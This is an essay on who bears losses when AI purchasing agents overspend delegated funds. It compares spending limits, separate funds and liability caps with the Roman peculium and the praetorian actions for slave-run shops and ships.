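# Delegating Limited Capital to AI Agents and the Roman Peculium

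## AI agents with money, and the Roman problem they resemble

AI agents are programs built on AI models that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each step. Those actions now include buying, selling and paying. An agent cannot own the money it spends. Existing US law also provides no way to hold agents responsible for losses, according to *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), a trade-press report from PYMNTS. Someone else therefore has to provide the capital and answer for the debts, and they will usually want to risk only part of their wealth.

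Roman slave-owners wanted the same thing. They ran shops, ships and banks through enslaved managers who, like AI agents, could own nothing. An owner could let such a manager hold a fund called a peculium. The jurist Pomponius described it, in Scott's 1932 translation, *The Digest or Pandects*, as property that the master has set aside with an account of its own. The owner often owed no more than the fund was worth. Lawyers have suggested since at least 2008 that AI agents should have something similar.

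### An order for 14,000 dollars

Suppose a shop gives an AI purchasing agent an account with 10,000 dollars to restock its shelves. The agent finds a wholesaler, bargains by e-mail and orders goods for 14,000 dollars on thirty days' credit. The wholesaler delivers. When the invoice falls due, the agent pays the 10,000 dollars in the account, and the wholesaler is still owed 4,000 dollars.

The shop is the principal, the person or organization that an agent acts for and that supplies its money. The wholesaler is the counterparty, who chooses to deal with the agent and could have asked for cash, checked a reference or declined the order. A stranger is someone the agent harms who never chose to deal with it and so had no chance to take such precautions. For example, if the agent sends so many requests to a florist's website while comparing prices that the site goes down for a day, the florist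 is a stranger.

The agent has no money to pay the 4,000 dollars, so either the shop pays or the wholesaler bears the loss. Andrew Katz, a technology lawyer, raised nearly the same case in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), an article for the Society for Computers and Law. In his version, a programming error makes an agent overpay wildly, and the sellers claim the inflated price. Katz left open whether the principal should pay, having sent the agent into the market, or whether the sellers should have noticed that the agent was acting outside its authority and so cannot hold the principal to the bargain. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) still described the legal protections for AI purchases that go wrong as murky.

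The outcome depends largely on what the wholesaler could have known. If it saw only an order in the shop's name, of a normal size and at a normal price, it had no sign of the 10,000-dollar limit. If the shop had stated the limit in every message the agent sent, the wholesaler took the risk knowingly. The case is harder when the order is merely unusual, say three times the shop's usual quantity, and a careful seller would have called to check.

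Ulpian, writing in the early third century, observed (in Scott's translation) that people who deal with a shop's manager can usually look into his standing first, while those who supply a ship's captain often have neither the time nor the place to do so. He thought this strengthened the case for making the shipowner liable. A seller who has to accept or refuse an AI agent's order within seconds is closer to the captain's supplier, unless the seller's own software can check the agent's authority just as fast.

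Members of an exchange can sign a framework agreement in advance that fixes who is liable when an automated trade goes wrong. Katz accepted that this works among members but objected that excluding everyone else reduces the number of possible deals. That number grows with the square of the number of traders, so a market with half the members offers about a quarter of the possible deals. A purchasing agent is useful largely because it can find sellers the principal has never met, and those sellers have not signed the agreement.

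If the order does bind the shop, we still have to settle whether the wholesaler can collect only from the 10,000-dollar account or also from the till, the delivery van and the savings.

### A spending limit, a separate fund and a liability cap

Whether the shop's owner has settled this by handing over only 10,000 dollars depends on how the owner did it. It may have been a spending limit, a technical control on how much an agent can pay out. It may have been ring-fencing, which keeps a set of assets separate from the principal's other assets. Or it may have come with a liability cap, a legal rule that limits how much of the principal's wealth claimants can reach. Any of these can exist without the other two.

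Suppose the agent pays with a card on the shop's general account, and the bank declines anything above 10,000 dollars in total. The shop has only a spending limit. The bank stops the payment, but the agent made the promise by e-mail, so the shop owes the other 4,000 dollars just as it would if the owner had placed the order and run out of cash.

A spending limit protects more when it restricts what an agent can promise as well as what it can pay. Katz counted eBay's automatic bidding as a simple purchasing agent because it places bids up to a maximum that the bidder sets. The same system makes the offers, so the bidder cannot end up owing more for an item than that maximum. An agent that bargains by e-mail has no such system to restrict its offers. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) makes a further point: "Authorization to spend is not authorization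 to judge." A limit on the amount doesn't prevent foolish purchases below it, so an agent can spend 9,900 dollars on goods nobody wants and still be within its limit.

The owner could instead remove the card limit and put the 10,000 dollars in a separate account. Ring-fencing of this kind can be more or less strict. The owner can keep a separate column in the books, hold the money under separate passwords, or place it in a trust or similar legal arrangement so that the shop's landlord cannot seize it for unpaid rent. Even the strictest version does not cap the shop's liability. If the agent orders more than 10,000 dollars of goods, the wholesaler can take the 10,000 dollars from the fund and sue the shop for the rest. A separate fund does not imply a spending limit either, since the agent may be free to empty it on one order and then draw on the shop's overdraft.

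A cap can also exist without a fund. The wholesaler may have agreed that the shop is liable for its agent's orders only up to 10,000 dollars. The shop then needs no special account and pays from whatever it has. Roman judges worked with the same kind of cap, which didn't require anyone to have set the money aside. The second-century jurist Gaius, in *Gai Institvtiones or Institutes of Roman Law*, gave the wording of an instruction to a judge to make the defendant pay "not more than ten thousand sesterces". The judge could award less, but if he awarded more, he became liable himself.

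The differences matter most if the shop fails before it has paid anything. Suppose it has 30,000 dollars, including the 10,000 meant for the agent, and owes the wholesaler the 14,000 dollars and its landlord another 50,000. Suppose also that creditors share the shop's assets in proportion to their claims, except that any legally separate fund goes first to those who dealt with the agent.

| What the shop had arranged | Wholesaler collects if the shop can pay its debts | Wholesaler collects if the shop fails |
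|---|---|---|
| Spending limit only | $14,000 | about $6,560 |
| Legally separate fund only | $14,000 | about $11,480 |
| Liability cap of $10,000 only | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Separate fund and cap together | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The cap alone is the worst arrangement for the wholesaler, who can claim only 10,000 dollars and must still share with the landlord. With the fund alone, the wholesaler takes the 10,000 dollars first and then competes with the landlord for the unpaid 4,000. Since the cap protects the shop from the wholesaler and the fund protects the wholesaler from the landlord, it makes sense to trade one for the other, as Katz proposed. The owner of a registered agent would get limited liability only by providing a ring-fenced fund.

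A cap can also be a fixed sum or, as with the peculium, follow the value of the fund. If the agent had already lost 4,000 dollars on an earlier purchase, the wholesaler could still claim 10,000 dollars under a fixed cap, but only 6,000 under a cap that follows the fund. The florist agreed to no terms, so the shop can limit what it owes her only if the general law provides a limit.

### The Roman household and the old rule

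All the property of a Roman household belonged to its head, the paterfamilias. The title depended on legal power rather than fatherhood. Ulpian, in Scott's translation, wrote that a man without a son could hold it, and that even a minor acquired it when his father died. The head had power over his slaves and over his children, whatever the children's age. One passage in Scott concerns a son who was still in his father's power while serving as a duumvir, one of a town's two chief magistrates. Women could also own slaves, and creditors could sue these women over what their slaves had promised.

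The slaves were human beings whom their owners held by force. Roman armies had captured many of them, and others were born to enslaved mothers. Owners had traditionally held the power of life and death over their slaves. *Gai Institutiones*, in Poste's version (1904), reports that by Gaius's time the emperor Antoninus had made killing one's own slave as punishable as killing someone else's, and had ordered intolerably cruel owners to sell their slaves. *Book I. Of Persons*, from the emperor Justinian's sixth-century textbook, defines slavery as an institution that makes one man the property of another "contrary to natural right", and then sets out its rules.

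There are moral objections to comparing Roman slaves with software. The comparison here is limited to what a seller could recover, and from whom, after dealing with someone who could neither own property nor answer in court. Even here, the Romans did not think of slaves simply as tools. Pelloso (2018), in *Serviles personae in Roman Law*, describes how the law of sale and agency viewed slaves as mere objects at some points and as real individuals at others. A slave who ran a shop was valuable to his owner because he could judge, bargain and give his word.

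Whatever a slave or a child in power acquired went to the head of the household. Gaius, again in Poste's translation, applied this rule to goods, promises made to the dependant, and legacies. If a testator named a slave as heir, the slave could accept only on his owner's command, and the owner then took the inheritance.

Losses did not pass to the master as gains did. In Scott's translation, Gaius wrote, "Our condition can be improved by our slaves, but it cannot be rendered worse." He stated elsewhere that nobody could sue a slave.

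Under these two rules, the shop's order would have gone worse for a seller in Rome. Suppose an enslaved buyer orders oil for 14,000 sesterces on credit. Once the seller delivers it, the oil belongs to the buyer's owner. The owner owes nothing, because a slave's promise could not make his owner's position worse, and the seller cannot sue the slave. The seller loses the whole price, whereas the modern wholesaler was sure of at least its first 10,000 dollars. A son in power was a slightly better risk in theory, since a court could give judgment against him, but he owned nothing from which to pay.

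Katz concluded that without further rules it would have been very unwise to contract with a slave. A careful seller would have demanded immediate payment in coins or obtained a promise directly from the owner, and either precaution would have defeated much of the purpose of having a manager. Owners therefore had as much to gain from a change as sellers did. Katz thought the likely default today is that the owner of a software agent is liable for everything it does, so the task is to limit that liability. Roman law had to create liability because it started from the opposite default, under which the owner was liable for nothing.

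Praetors, the magistrates in charge of civil justice, created new legal claims through their edicts. Rome had two praetors, one for citizens and one for cases that involved foreigners. Gaius, in Poste's translation, ascribed the greatest authority to their edicts and those of the curule aediles, the magistrates who oversaw the markets. In his edict a praetor announced which claims he would allow. When a plaintiff brought such a claim, the praetor issued a formula, a short instruction telling a judge what the plaintiff had to prove and what to award if he did. A new formula amounted to a new lawsuit, and the older law remained in force. The jurist Paulus, in a passage on ship-captains translated by Scott, noted that the edict let a creditor sue the person who ran the ship while keeping his right to sue the captain. Ulpian reported that the praetor did the same with business managers because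 it was fair that people who benefit from a manager's acts also answer for his contracts.

Gaius described six such lawsuits. Three made the owner liable in full (the actio quod iussu, the actio exercitoria and the actio institoria), and three made him liable only up to a limit (the actio de peculio, the actio de in rem verso and the actio tributoria). The same facts could support more than one of them. A seller owed 14,000 sesterces would first look for grounds to claim the full sum, such as the owner's having appointed the buyer to manage the business. Gaius remarked that nobody who could recover the whole sum would be foolish enough to take on the trouble of proving that a peculium existed and was large enough to pay him.

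## The separate fund and the owner's limited liability

Gaius was right that it was hard to prove what a peculium held, because most of the evidence was in the owner's account books. The rules on the peculium take up much of Book 15 of the Digest, Justinian's collection of excerpts from earlier jurists, published in 533.

### What counted as a peculium

Owners gave slaves funds long before anyone could sue over those funds. Richard Gamauf, a historian of Roman law, thinks the practice began on farms. In his chapter of Schermaier (2023), *The Position of Roman Slaves*, he describes owners who let slaves feed themselves by using a little land and, later, grazing some animals. The owner spent less on food and the slaves worked harder. According to Buckland (1908), *The Roman Law of Slavery*, the early funds seem to have been small savings, but by the start of the Empire a peculium could be very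 large.

The oldest surviving legal definition of the peculium comes from Tubero, a jurist of the late Republic. In the translation Gamauf uses, it is property that a slave, "with the master's permission, keeps in a separate account of his own", less anything the slave owes the master.

Pomponius decided what belonged to the peculium by what the owner had done, not by the slave's own accounts, because the owner could enlarge, reduce or remove it whenever he liked. A secret hoard didn't count. If it did, he pointed out, anything a slave stole from his owner would become part of the peculium. But the owner needed only a general idea of what it contained, and elsewhere Pomponius included things the owner had never heard of but would have allowed.

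Paulus wrote that an owner could not add something of his own to the peculium just by wishing to. He had to deliver it to the slave or, if the slave already had it, treat it as delivered. Mazzoleni's *Brevi note in tema di administratio peculii* (2021) accordingly names two requirements, physical delivery and the owner's will. An entry in the accounts could not replace them. If an owner recorded that he owed his slave 1,000 sesterces, but had never borrowed the money or come to owe it in some other way, the entry added nothing to the peculium. Taking property out was easier, since in Paulus's view a thing left the peculium as soon as the owner no longer wanted it there.

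Property that the slave had gathered himself required fewer formalities. In the Latin, which Mazzoleni prints, Ulpian writes that an owner need not grant a peculium but must not have taken it away. An owner who saw a slave putting aside tips and spare rations, and left them with him, could therefore create a peculium without saying anything. Scott's translation, "but that it cannot be taken away", is misleading because it would make the fund permanent.

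Almost anything could go into the fund: land, livestock, goods, inheritances, claims against outsiders, and other slaves, who might hold smaller funds of their own. Money the owner actually owed the slave normally counted too. Clothes the owner gave the slave for his permanent use were part of the peculium, but clothes for waiting at table were not. Things the slave was only holding for someone else were also excluded. Africanus, a second-century jurist, discussed a man who had deposited ten aurei, or gold coins, with a son in his father's power. The coins still belonged to the depositor, so he could claim them back and no other creditor could include them when valuing the fund.

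### Power to spend the fund

Under the actio de peculio, a slave could incur debts that his owner had to pay, up to the value of the peculium. The property in the peculium still belonged to the owner, however. Buckland notes that a slave always needed his owner's consent to transfer the owner's property, but that the owner could consent in general terms or ratify a transfer afterwards. Free administration was a general consent to transfers from the peculium, and Ulpian wrote that an owner had to grant it expressly.

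The difference mattered when the slave paid for something. Suppose the enslaved oil buyer has 5,000 sesterces in his peculium and gives them to the seller. If he has free administration, or permission for this payment, the coins become the seller's. Otherwise they still belong to the owner, who may be able to reclaim them. The seller would then have to sue for his price.

Mazzoleni points out that nobody would have traded with a slave on those terms, because the slave could not validly pay and a lawsuit might be the only way to get the money. This is one reason to doubt that the separate grant was always necessary. Scholars disagree on whether the classical jurists required the grant or Justinian's compilers added the requirement to the older texts, and Mazzoleni considers the doubts well founded. Gamauf supposes that slaves could spend small sums, or money they had earned themselves, without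 a formal grant. He admits that this is an assumption for Rome, based on comparison with other slave societies.

Even free administration had limits. Paulus wrote that an owner who granted it was understood to permit in general what he would have permitted in the particular case. A slave could sell oil from the fund at the market price, but he couldn't give a jar to a friend, because free administration didn't cover gifts.

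The power lapsed if the slave ran away, if someone stole him, or if nobody knew whether he was alive. Paulus gave no reason in the surviving passage, but his general test suggests one, since an owner would hardly approve the sales of a slave who had fled. The owner could still be liable after the power lapsed. If an enemy captured a slave who owed money, Paulus allowed the lender to sue the owner without the usual one-year limit for as long as the slave could still return under Roman law.

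### Dealings that bound the owner

In Scott's translation, the praetor's edict covered "Whatever business is transacted with him who is under the control of another." According to Gamauf, the statement of claim in the formula named the slave as the buyer and required the judge to treat him as if he were free. The part Gaius called the condemnatio then limited the award to the value of the peculium, with the words *dumtaxat de peculio* ("only to the extent of the peculium") or similar wording.

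The seller of the oil therefore had to prove that he had dealt with a slave in the defendant's power, that the sale would have created a valid debt if the buyer had been free, and that the fund could cover the debt at the time of judgment. He did not have to prove that the owner knew about the order. The owner could even be a child or someone the law treated as insane. The slave could be a woman, and Gaius mentioned tailors and weavers as typical cases.

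This lawsuit clearly covered sales and loans. Guarantees were harder, because a slave who guaranteed a friend's debt got nothing for the fund in return. The jurists made the owner liable only if the slave gave the guarantee for the business of the peculium or of the owner, but a son's guarantee always bound his father up to the value of the peculium. The same distinction applied to penalties under an arbitration agreement, which bound a son's father but not a slave's owner. If a slave stole something, the victim could use this lawsuit to recover only what the owner had gained from the theft.

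An owner could not avoid liability under the actio de peculio by telling people not to deal with the slave. Gaius stated the rule without qualification, and Paulus applied it to a shop notice that forbade business with a slave named Januarius. The notice protected the owner from full liability for a manager but not from the actio de peculio. Buckland's chapter on liabilities explains that the claim depended on the existence of the fund, not on the owner's wishes, so the liability was "in a sense not of the master but of the peculium".

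This was less hard on the owner than it may seem. Although he had warned everyone, he had also left the slave with property that attracted trade, and he could lose no more than its value. If he wanted to owe nothing, he could take the fund away, provided he did so honestly.

### What the fund was worth at judgment

The judge valued the peculium as it stood at judgment, whatever the seller had reasonably believed about its size when he delivered the oil. If the fund held 14,000 sesterces in March and 3,000 at judgment in September, the seller could recover at most 3,000.

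The rule could also help the creditor. The first-century jurists Proculus and Pegasus let him begin his suit while the peculium was empty, as long as it held something by the time of judgment. A peculium continued to exist even when empty. Pomponius explained that it filled up again, without a new grant, if the owner later forgave a debt or someone paid money in. A creditor who had recovered only part of his debt could sue again if the fund grew, but he could not make the owner give security for future growth.

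Claims against outsiders were difficult to value. A customer might owe the slave 2,000 sesterces, but collecting it would cost money and might fail. Scaevola, another second-century jurist, therefore held that the owner did not have to pay the full amount of these claims. The owner could instead transfer them to the creditor and let him try to collect.

The judge then deducted whatever the slave owed his owner. Strictly, a slave could not owe anything, and Ulpian conceded that the word was misused here to describe a fact rather than a legal obligation. The debt could arise, for example, from a loan by the owner or from money the slave had stolen from him. For a theft, the owner could deduct his actual loss but not the extra penalty he could have claimed from an outsider.

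Ulpian justified the deduction on the presumption that the owner had already proceeded against his slave, ahead of the other creditors. Scott's translation calls the owner "more diligent" than the others, but the Latin verb, *praevenisse*, more exactly means to have come first. The owner could never actually have sued his own slave, so the presumption gave him priority without a suit.

The deduction covered more than the owner's own loans. Servius, a jurist of the late Republic, added debts to anyone else in the owner's power, which would include his children and other slaves. Later jurists added debts to the owner's wards. They disagreed about an owner who had guaranteed one of his slave's debts but had not yet paid anything. Julian, who wrote in the second century, let him deduct the amount at once. Marcellus preferred that the owner pay the creditor who was suing, if that creditor gave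 security to return the money if the owner later had to pay on his guarantee.

The outside creditors then competed for what remained. Gaius gave priority to the first to obtain judgment, even if another had sued earlier. A few favoured claims, such as those of a ward whose property the slave had managed, were exceptions to this rule, but even these came after the owner's.

Suppose the slave's property is worth 100, and he owes 60 to his owner and 50 to each of two merchants for goods they sold him. The judge deducts the owner's 60, which leaves 40. The merchant who wins judgment first gets all 40, and the other gets nothing. If they had shared equally, each would have received 20. The owner pays out 40 and keeps property worth 60, which covers his own claim in full.

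The owner could affect this result by how he set up the fund. If he had given the slave the 60 outright, the merchants could have claimed against the whole 100, and both would have been paid. Because he lent it, he is paid before them. The slave's shop might look the same to a customer in either case. The loan had to be real, since Pomponius did not accept a debt that existed only in the owner's accounts. An owner who knew that his slave was trading with goods from the peculium could lose his priority over those goods.

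### Withdrawals and the one-year limit

An owner who expected a lawsuit had a reason to empty the fund, so the praetor counted whatever the owner had removed in bad faith as still part of it. Ulpian applied this to an owner who took the peculium away, or who moved it to someone else because he expected a claim. The rule also covered an owner who let the slave muddle the fund's affairs to the creditors' disadvantage. Gamauf suggests that a judge might have been suspicious of a slave who suddenly began spending more on his family or hobbies, since the owner lost nothing by letting the slave enjoy money that the creditors were about to take.

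Paying one genuine creditor before another was not bad faith, even if nothing was left for the second. An owner also did not have to restore money that the slave owed him. Once he had repaid a wrongful withdrawal to one creditor, he did not have to repay it again to the next.

The table adds these rules to the example of the two merchants. It shows what each would receive if the fund changed before the first judgment, assuming that both then obtain judgment, one shortly after the other.

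| Change before judgment | Fund after deduction | First merchant receives | Second merchant receives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| The slave earns another 30 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| The slave loses 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The owner honestly withdraws 80 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| The owner withdraws 80 to defeat the merchants | 40 | 40 | 0 |

When the owner withdraws 80, the first 60 repays his loan, so he has nothing left to deduct. The merchants lose the other 20 unless he acted in bad faith, in which case the judge adds it back. The merchants would have to prove what the owner had in mind, and he could say he had simply needed the money.

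The slave's losses are a bigger problem for the merchants than the owner's withdrawals, because no rule restores what the slave loses. The 50 left in the fund does not cover the owner's loan of 60, so he loses 10, but the merchants lose everything they are owed.

While the slave remained in the owner's power, creditors could sue on the peculium at any time. If the slave died, or if the owner sold or freed him, they had one year to sue. The year began only when they could first sue, so a creditor whose debt depended on a future event did not lose his claim while he waited for it. Ulpian thought the limit reasonable because the peculium ended with the death or sale, and a further year of liability was enough.

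A sale also let creditors sue either the new owner or, within the year, the old one. If the first suit did not recover the whole debt, they could then sue the other owner. But they could sue the old owner only if he had kept some of the fund. If he had sold the slave together with the peculium and handed both over, they could not sue him even within the year. The price he received for the slave did not count as peculium, although a separate price for the fund did.

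When several people owned a slave jointly, a creditor could sue any one of them for the whole amount. Gaius thought it unjust to make someone who had dealt with one slave divide his claim among several opponents. The judge normally also counted the other owners' parts of the fund, and the owner who paid could recover from his partners whatever he had paid beyond his own share.

### Eight aurei allowed, ten paid

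Julian discussed a case in which an owner permits his slave to buy another slave for eight aurei. The slave agrees to pay ten, writes to his owner that the price was eight, and receives permission to pay eight out of the owner's money. He then pays the seller ten.

In Scott's translation, the owner "can recover only two aurei on this ground", but it is unclear from whom or why. The Latin verb is *vindicare*, which means to claim a thing as its owner. The owner had consented to the payment of only eight coins, so those now belonged to the seller. The other two were still the owner's, and he could claim them from the seller.

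But the slave had promised ten, so the seller was two aurei short and could sue for them. Julian allowed this claim only up to the value of the peculium after the owner's deduction. If that value was five aurei, the seller received the full price. If it was one, he ended up with nine aurei, and if the peculium was empty, he ended up with eight.

Julian thus treated the payment and the promise separately. The owner's limit of eight aurei determined which coins the seller could keep, and the peculium determined how much of the remaining price he could collect. The slave's lie about the price affected neither result, and Julian did not ask whether the seller knew of the limit. The purchase could cost the owner at most the eight aurei he had approved plus whatever was in the peculium.

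The result would probably have been different if the two extra coins had come from the peculium and the slave had free administration. An owner who lets a slave manage a fund would normally let him use it to complete a purchase, so the payment would stand and the seller would not need to sue. A seller who received ten identical coins could not tell which case applied.

### What a seller could not know

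Ulpian wrote that a person who contracts with a slave looks to the whole peculium, wherever it may be, as if it were the slave's own estate. Buckland similarly thought the fund made it more or less safe to do business with a slave. But someone selling to a slave could see very little of what determined the fund's value.

A creditor could look at the shop, the stock and the other slaves who worked there, but they might not belong to the fund. The owner could have lent or leased the equipment, and a customer could have left the silver on the shelf for safekeeping. The owner's deduction was even harder to discover, because it depended on loans and unpaid accounts within the household, and perhaps on what the slave owed to a child under the owner's guardianship.

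The seller also could not easily find out how many other people had given the slave credit. Each might have looked at the same stock and thought it sufficient. Even if the seller had seen the accounts on the day of the sale, he would have learned only what the fund was worth that day, but his recovery depended on its value months later and on whether another creditor reached judgment before him.

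The slave's authority was just as difficult to check. A merchant in a distant port could not readily tell whether a slave had free administration or had lost it by running away a month earlier. If the owner freed or sold the slave, the merchant might not hear of it for some time, and the one-year limit for suing the former owner would already be running.

Trade with slaves was still possible. A seller could limit the credit he gave, and he would often have dealt with the same slave before. He could also ask for a guarantor. Julian held that a guarantor was liable even if the peculium was empty when he gave his guarantee, so the seller would have someone else to sue, and he could check that person's means before delivering the goods.

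## Full liability for an appointed manager

Around 222, a man named Callistus had a claim under a slave's contract for more than the slave's peculium was worth. The owner replied that he owed only the value of the peculium. Callistus asked the emperor, Alexander Severus, whether he could sue the owner for the rest and, if so, on what ground. In *Callistus' Case*, Zwalve (2002) treats this as a question about limited liability, which he considers the central subject of business law.

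A creditor could recover the whole debt from the owner if the owner had put the slave in charge of a business and the debt arose from it, or if the owner had ordered the transaction himself. Letting the slave hold some property was usually not enough to make the owner liable for the full amount.

### Putting someone in charge

Under the actio institoria (from *institor*, Latin for a business manager), whoever appointed a manager was liable in full for the contracts the manager made within the business. If the owner of the enslaved oil buyer had appointed him to buy oil for a shop, the seller could claim all 14,000 sesterces from the owner, even if the peculium held only 3,000 or the slave had no peculium.

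The formula probably resembled that of the actio de peculio but did not cap the award. Candy (2019), in *The Historical Development of Roman Maritime Law during the Late Republic*, calls this the most influential reconstruction, although some scholars doubt that a formula could name a slave as owing anything.

The praetor's reason, that people who gain from a manager's acts should answer for his contracts, does not fully explain this. An owner whose shop had earned him 2,000 sesterces in a year could owe 14,000 on one order. Gaius gave another reason, discussed by Candy, that someone who deals with a manager relies more on the good faith of the person who appointed him than on the manager's own. This accounts better for both the full liability and its limits. A man who sells oil to a slave appointed to buy it can reasonably say that he trusted the owner, but not if he sells the same slave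 a racehorse.

The praetor gave customers a claim against the owner but did not give the owner a matching claim against customers. Ulpian, in *On the Edict*, explained that an owner who employed his own slave did not need one, because he acquired the slave's claims automatically. If he employed a free man or someone else's slave, he could sue the manager or the manager's owner. Marcellus wanted to let the owner of the business sue the customers as well, and Gaius accepted this where the owner had no other way to protect himself.

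It made no difference whether the manager was a man or a woman, slave or free. Gaius wrote that many people put boys and girls in charge of shops, and Ulpian held that anyone who appointed a child had only himself to blame. The manager did not need to work in a shop. Muleteers and travelling clothes-sellers counted as managers, as did a slave whom a shopkeeper sent far away to buy stock. Paulus excluded a steward who only collected revenue, but he thought it fair to allow a similar claim if the owner had also appointed the steward to sell goods.

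The one-year limit on the actio de peculio did not apply here, and creditors could also sue the owner's heirs. If the owner died, the manager's contracts could bind the estate before any heir had accepted it. Ulpian protected a customer who had not heard of the death. Pomponius went further and saw no fault in a customer who knew of the death but continued to deal with the manager.

### Buying, selling and borrowing

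A manager's contract bound the owner only if it concerned the matter for which the owner had appointed him. Ulpian wrote that buyers could sue the owner over sales by a manager appointed to sell goods, and sellers could sue over purchases by a manager appointed to buy them. But if a manager appointed to buy sold something instead, the buyer could not use this lawsuit against the owner. The first-century jurist Cassius took the same view.

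The jurists read the appointment as covering more than the act the owner had named. If a manager who bought and sold oil ran short and borrowed some from another dealer, Ulpian held the owner liable for that loan. He also allowed a claim by someone who lent money to a manager appointed to buy stock or to pay the shop's rent. In another of his cases, a manager sold oil, took a ring from the buyer as a token of the bargain, and failed to give it back. Unless the owner had told the manager to sell only for cash, he was liable for the ring, because taking it was part of selling oil.

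It is less clear what happened when the owner had forbidden something such a manager would normally do. Ulpian made an exception to the rule on loans if the owner had forbidden the manager to borrow, but he did not say in that passage whether the lender had to know about the ban. His rules on public notices suggest that a secret ban did not protect the owner. Proculus had earlier given the owner a defence if he had told a particular lender not to lend to his manager and the lender did so anyway, though the lender could still sue on the peculium.

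The customer's claim could also depend on the role the owner had given the person left in the shop. Ulpian described a fuller, or clothes cleaner, who set out on a long journey and left his equipped shop to his apprentices. One of them took in a customer's clothing and ran off with it. The fuller was liable under the actio institoria if he had left the apprentice as manager of the business, but not if he had left him as what Scott's translation calls an ordinary agent, though the customer might have seen the apprentice do the same work in either role. If the fuller had told the customer that he could trust the workmen, the customer could sue on the fuller's own contract to clean the clothes.

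An owner could also give one slave several kinds of authority. In one case, a man put a slave in charge of an oil business at Arles and separately authorized him to borrow money. A lender sued on the assumption that the slave had borrowed for the oil business, but he couldn't prove it and lost. Normally he could not have sued again on the same debt, but Julian allowed him another claim because the slave had authority to borrow whether or not the money was for oil.

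### Notices outside the shop

An owner who wanted a slave to work in his shop without making contracts there could put up a notice forbidding the public to deal with the slave. Ulpian held that an owner who did this had not appointed the slave as manager. The owner therefore escaped full liability but was still subject to the actio de peculio.

The notice had to be in plain letters that a person standing on the ground could read. The owner had to put it in front of the shop or other place of business, where people would see it. He had to write it in Greek or Latin, depending on the place, so that nobody could claim not to know the script. If the owner had done all this, the court would not listen to a customer who said he could not read or had not seen it. Ulpian reasoned that many people could read and that the notice was in plain view.

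This was hard on illiterate customers, who would have had to ask someone what the notice said. But the owner could not know which customers could read, so the jurists had to either expect those who couldn't to ask or require the owner to warn every customer in person.

The notice also had to stay visible and readable. An owner was liable for contracts made before he posted the notice or while something hid it. He was also liable if rain or age made it unreadable or someone took it down, even if he had done nothing wrong. The owner was better placed than his customers to check that the notice was still there.

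Ulpian gave the same answer when the manager removed the notice in order to deceive a customer. Because the owner had chosen the manager, the owner bore the loss unless the customer had taken part in the fraud. By the same reasoning, if the shop's AI purchasing agent left its 10,000-dollar limit out of a message to the wholesaler, the shop would bear the loss.

A notice could restrict business without stopping it. The owner could require customers to give a pledge, to deal through a particular person, or to deal with several managers together. He could also exclude one person or a whole class of merchants. Ulpian did not mention a limit on price, but one would presumably have counted as another condition. The seller of the oil could then have read outside the shop that the slave was not allowed to spend more than 10,000 sesterces on an order.

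But if the owner kept changing whom he excluded, all of them could sue him. A merchant who had seen his own name removed from the notice on Monday could not be expected to check again on Tuesday before delivering his goods. Ulpian's reason was that people who make contracts should not be deceived.

An owner who banned all contracts also gave up the benefits of having a manager. Ulpian regarded the person left in such a shop as a caretaker, who could not sell even the cheapest article in it. If the caretaker was someone else's slave, customers could still sue that slave's owner. In Paulus's example, the manager of a business was a slave belonging to Titius. Customers could normally sue either Titius or the person who had appointed the slave, but after a ban they could sue only Titius.

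### Captains and their substitutes

The actio exercitoria applied similar rules to ships. The defendant was the *exercitor*, the operator who received the ship's earnings, whether he owned or leased the ship. He was liable in full for contracts that the captain made within his appointment, which normally included carrying goods or passengers, buying supplies, arranging repairs and paying the crew. An ordinary sailor's contracts did not bind the operator. If the captain was free, a creditor could sue either him or the operator, but not both.

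The jurists protected the captain's suppliers more than a shop's customers because the suppliers often had no time to investigate him. For example, when a captain appointed a substitute, Julian held that the substitute's contracts bound the operator even if the operator knew nothing of the appointment. Ulpian agreed, and held that the contracts were binding even if the operator had forbidden the appointment, perhaps by telling the captain, "You shall not employ Titius as master." He reasoned that the welfare of people who used ships required this.

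A merchant in port would see Titius in command and have no reason to suspect that the operator had given the first captain a private instruction. The operator had at least chosen the first captain, and could try to recover his loss from him. If the operator had to bear this risk, he might also choose his captains more carefully.

Candy reports that critics before the 1960s tended to think that later editors, not Ulpian, wrote the appeal to the welfare of those who used ships. Most scholars now accept the passage as Ulpian's, although some still consider the ruling on a forbidden substitute a later addition. Candy finds no evidence before Julian, in the second century, that a substitute could bind an operator who was unaware of him, and none before Ulpian, in the early third, that a substitute could bind an operator who had forbidden the appointment. Before Julian, the operator probably had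 to know of the substitute and consent.

The operator could still restrict what business a captain did. If he appointed the captain only to collect freight charges, a contract to hire out the ship did not bind the operator. The same was true if he had limited the captain to cargoes such as vegetables or hemp and the captain took on marble. If he had appointed two captains on the condition that neither acted without the other, a merchant who dealt with only one could not hold the operator liable.

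Ulpian did not directly explain why a ban on marble worked when a ban on Titius did not, but he pointed out that some ships were built for freight and others for passengers, that some suited rivers but not the sea, and that owners often confined a ship to particular waters. A merchant could therefore learn something about the captain's authority from the ship and its usual trade, but could not learn from them about a quarrel between the operator and Titius. Candy also thinks that operators probably had to announce their restrictions in a notice, as shop-owners did, though the surviving rules on notices concern businesses on land.

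Ships also received special treatment when the operator was a slave. If he ran the ship with his owner's consent and appointed a captain, the owner was liable in full for the captain's contracts. Consent alone did not make the owner fully liable when a slave ran a shop from his peculium and appointed a manager. Ulpian justified the difference by the great public importance of shipping. Candy notes a suggestion that Ulpian was thinking of Rome's grain supply.

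### Lending for repairs

A captain far from home might need to borrow money from a lender who could not monitor how he spent it. The second-century jurist Africanus discussed a captain named Stichus who borrowed money, saying it was for ship repairs. The operator wanted the lender to prove that Stichus had spent it on repairs. Africanus thought this unreasonable, since the lender would have had to take charge of the repairs himself to be sure of his claim.

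The lender did have to know that the loan was for something within the captain's appointment, so he had to make sure that the ship needed repairs when he handed over the money. If he lent much more than the repairs required, he could not recover the whole loan from the operator. For example, if the repairs would cost 3,000 sesterces and he lent 8,000, then on Candy's reading he could recover 3,000 from the operator and would need some other claim for the remaining 5,000.

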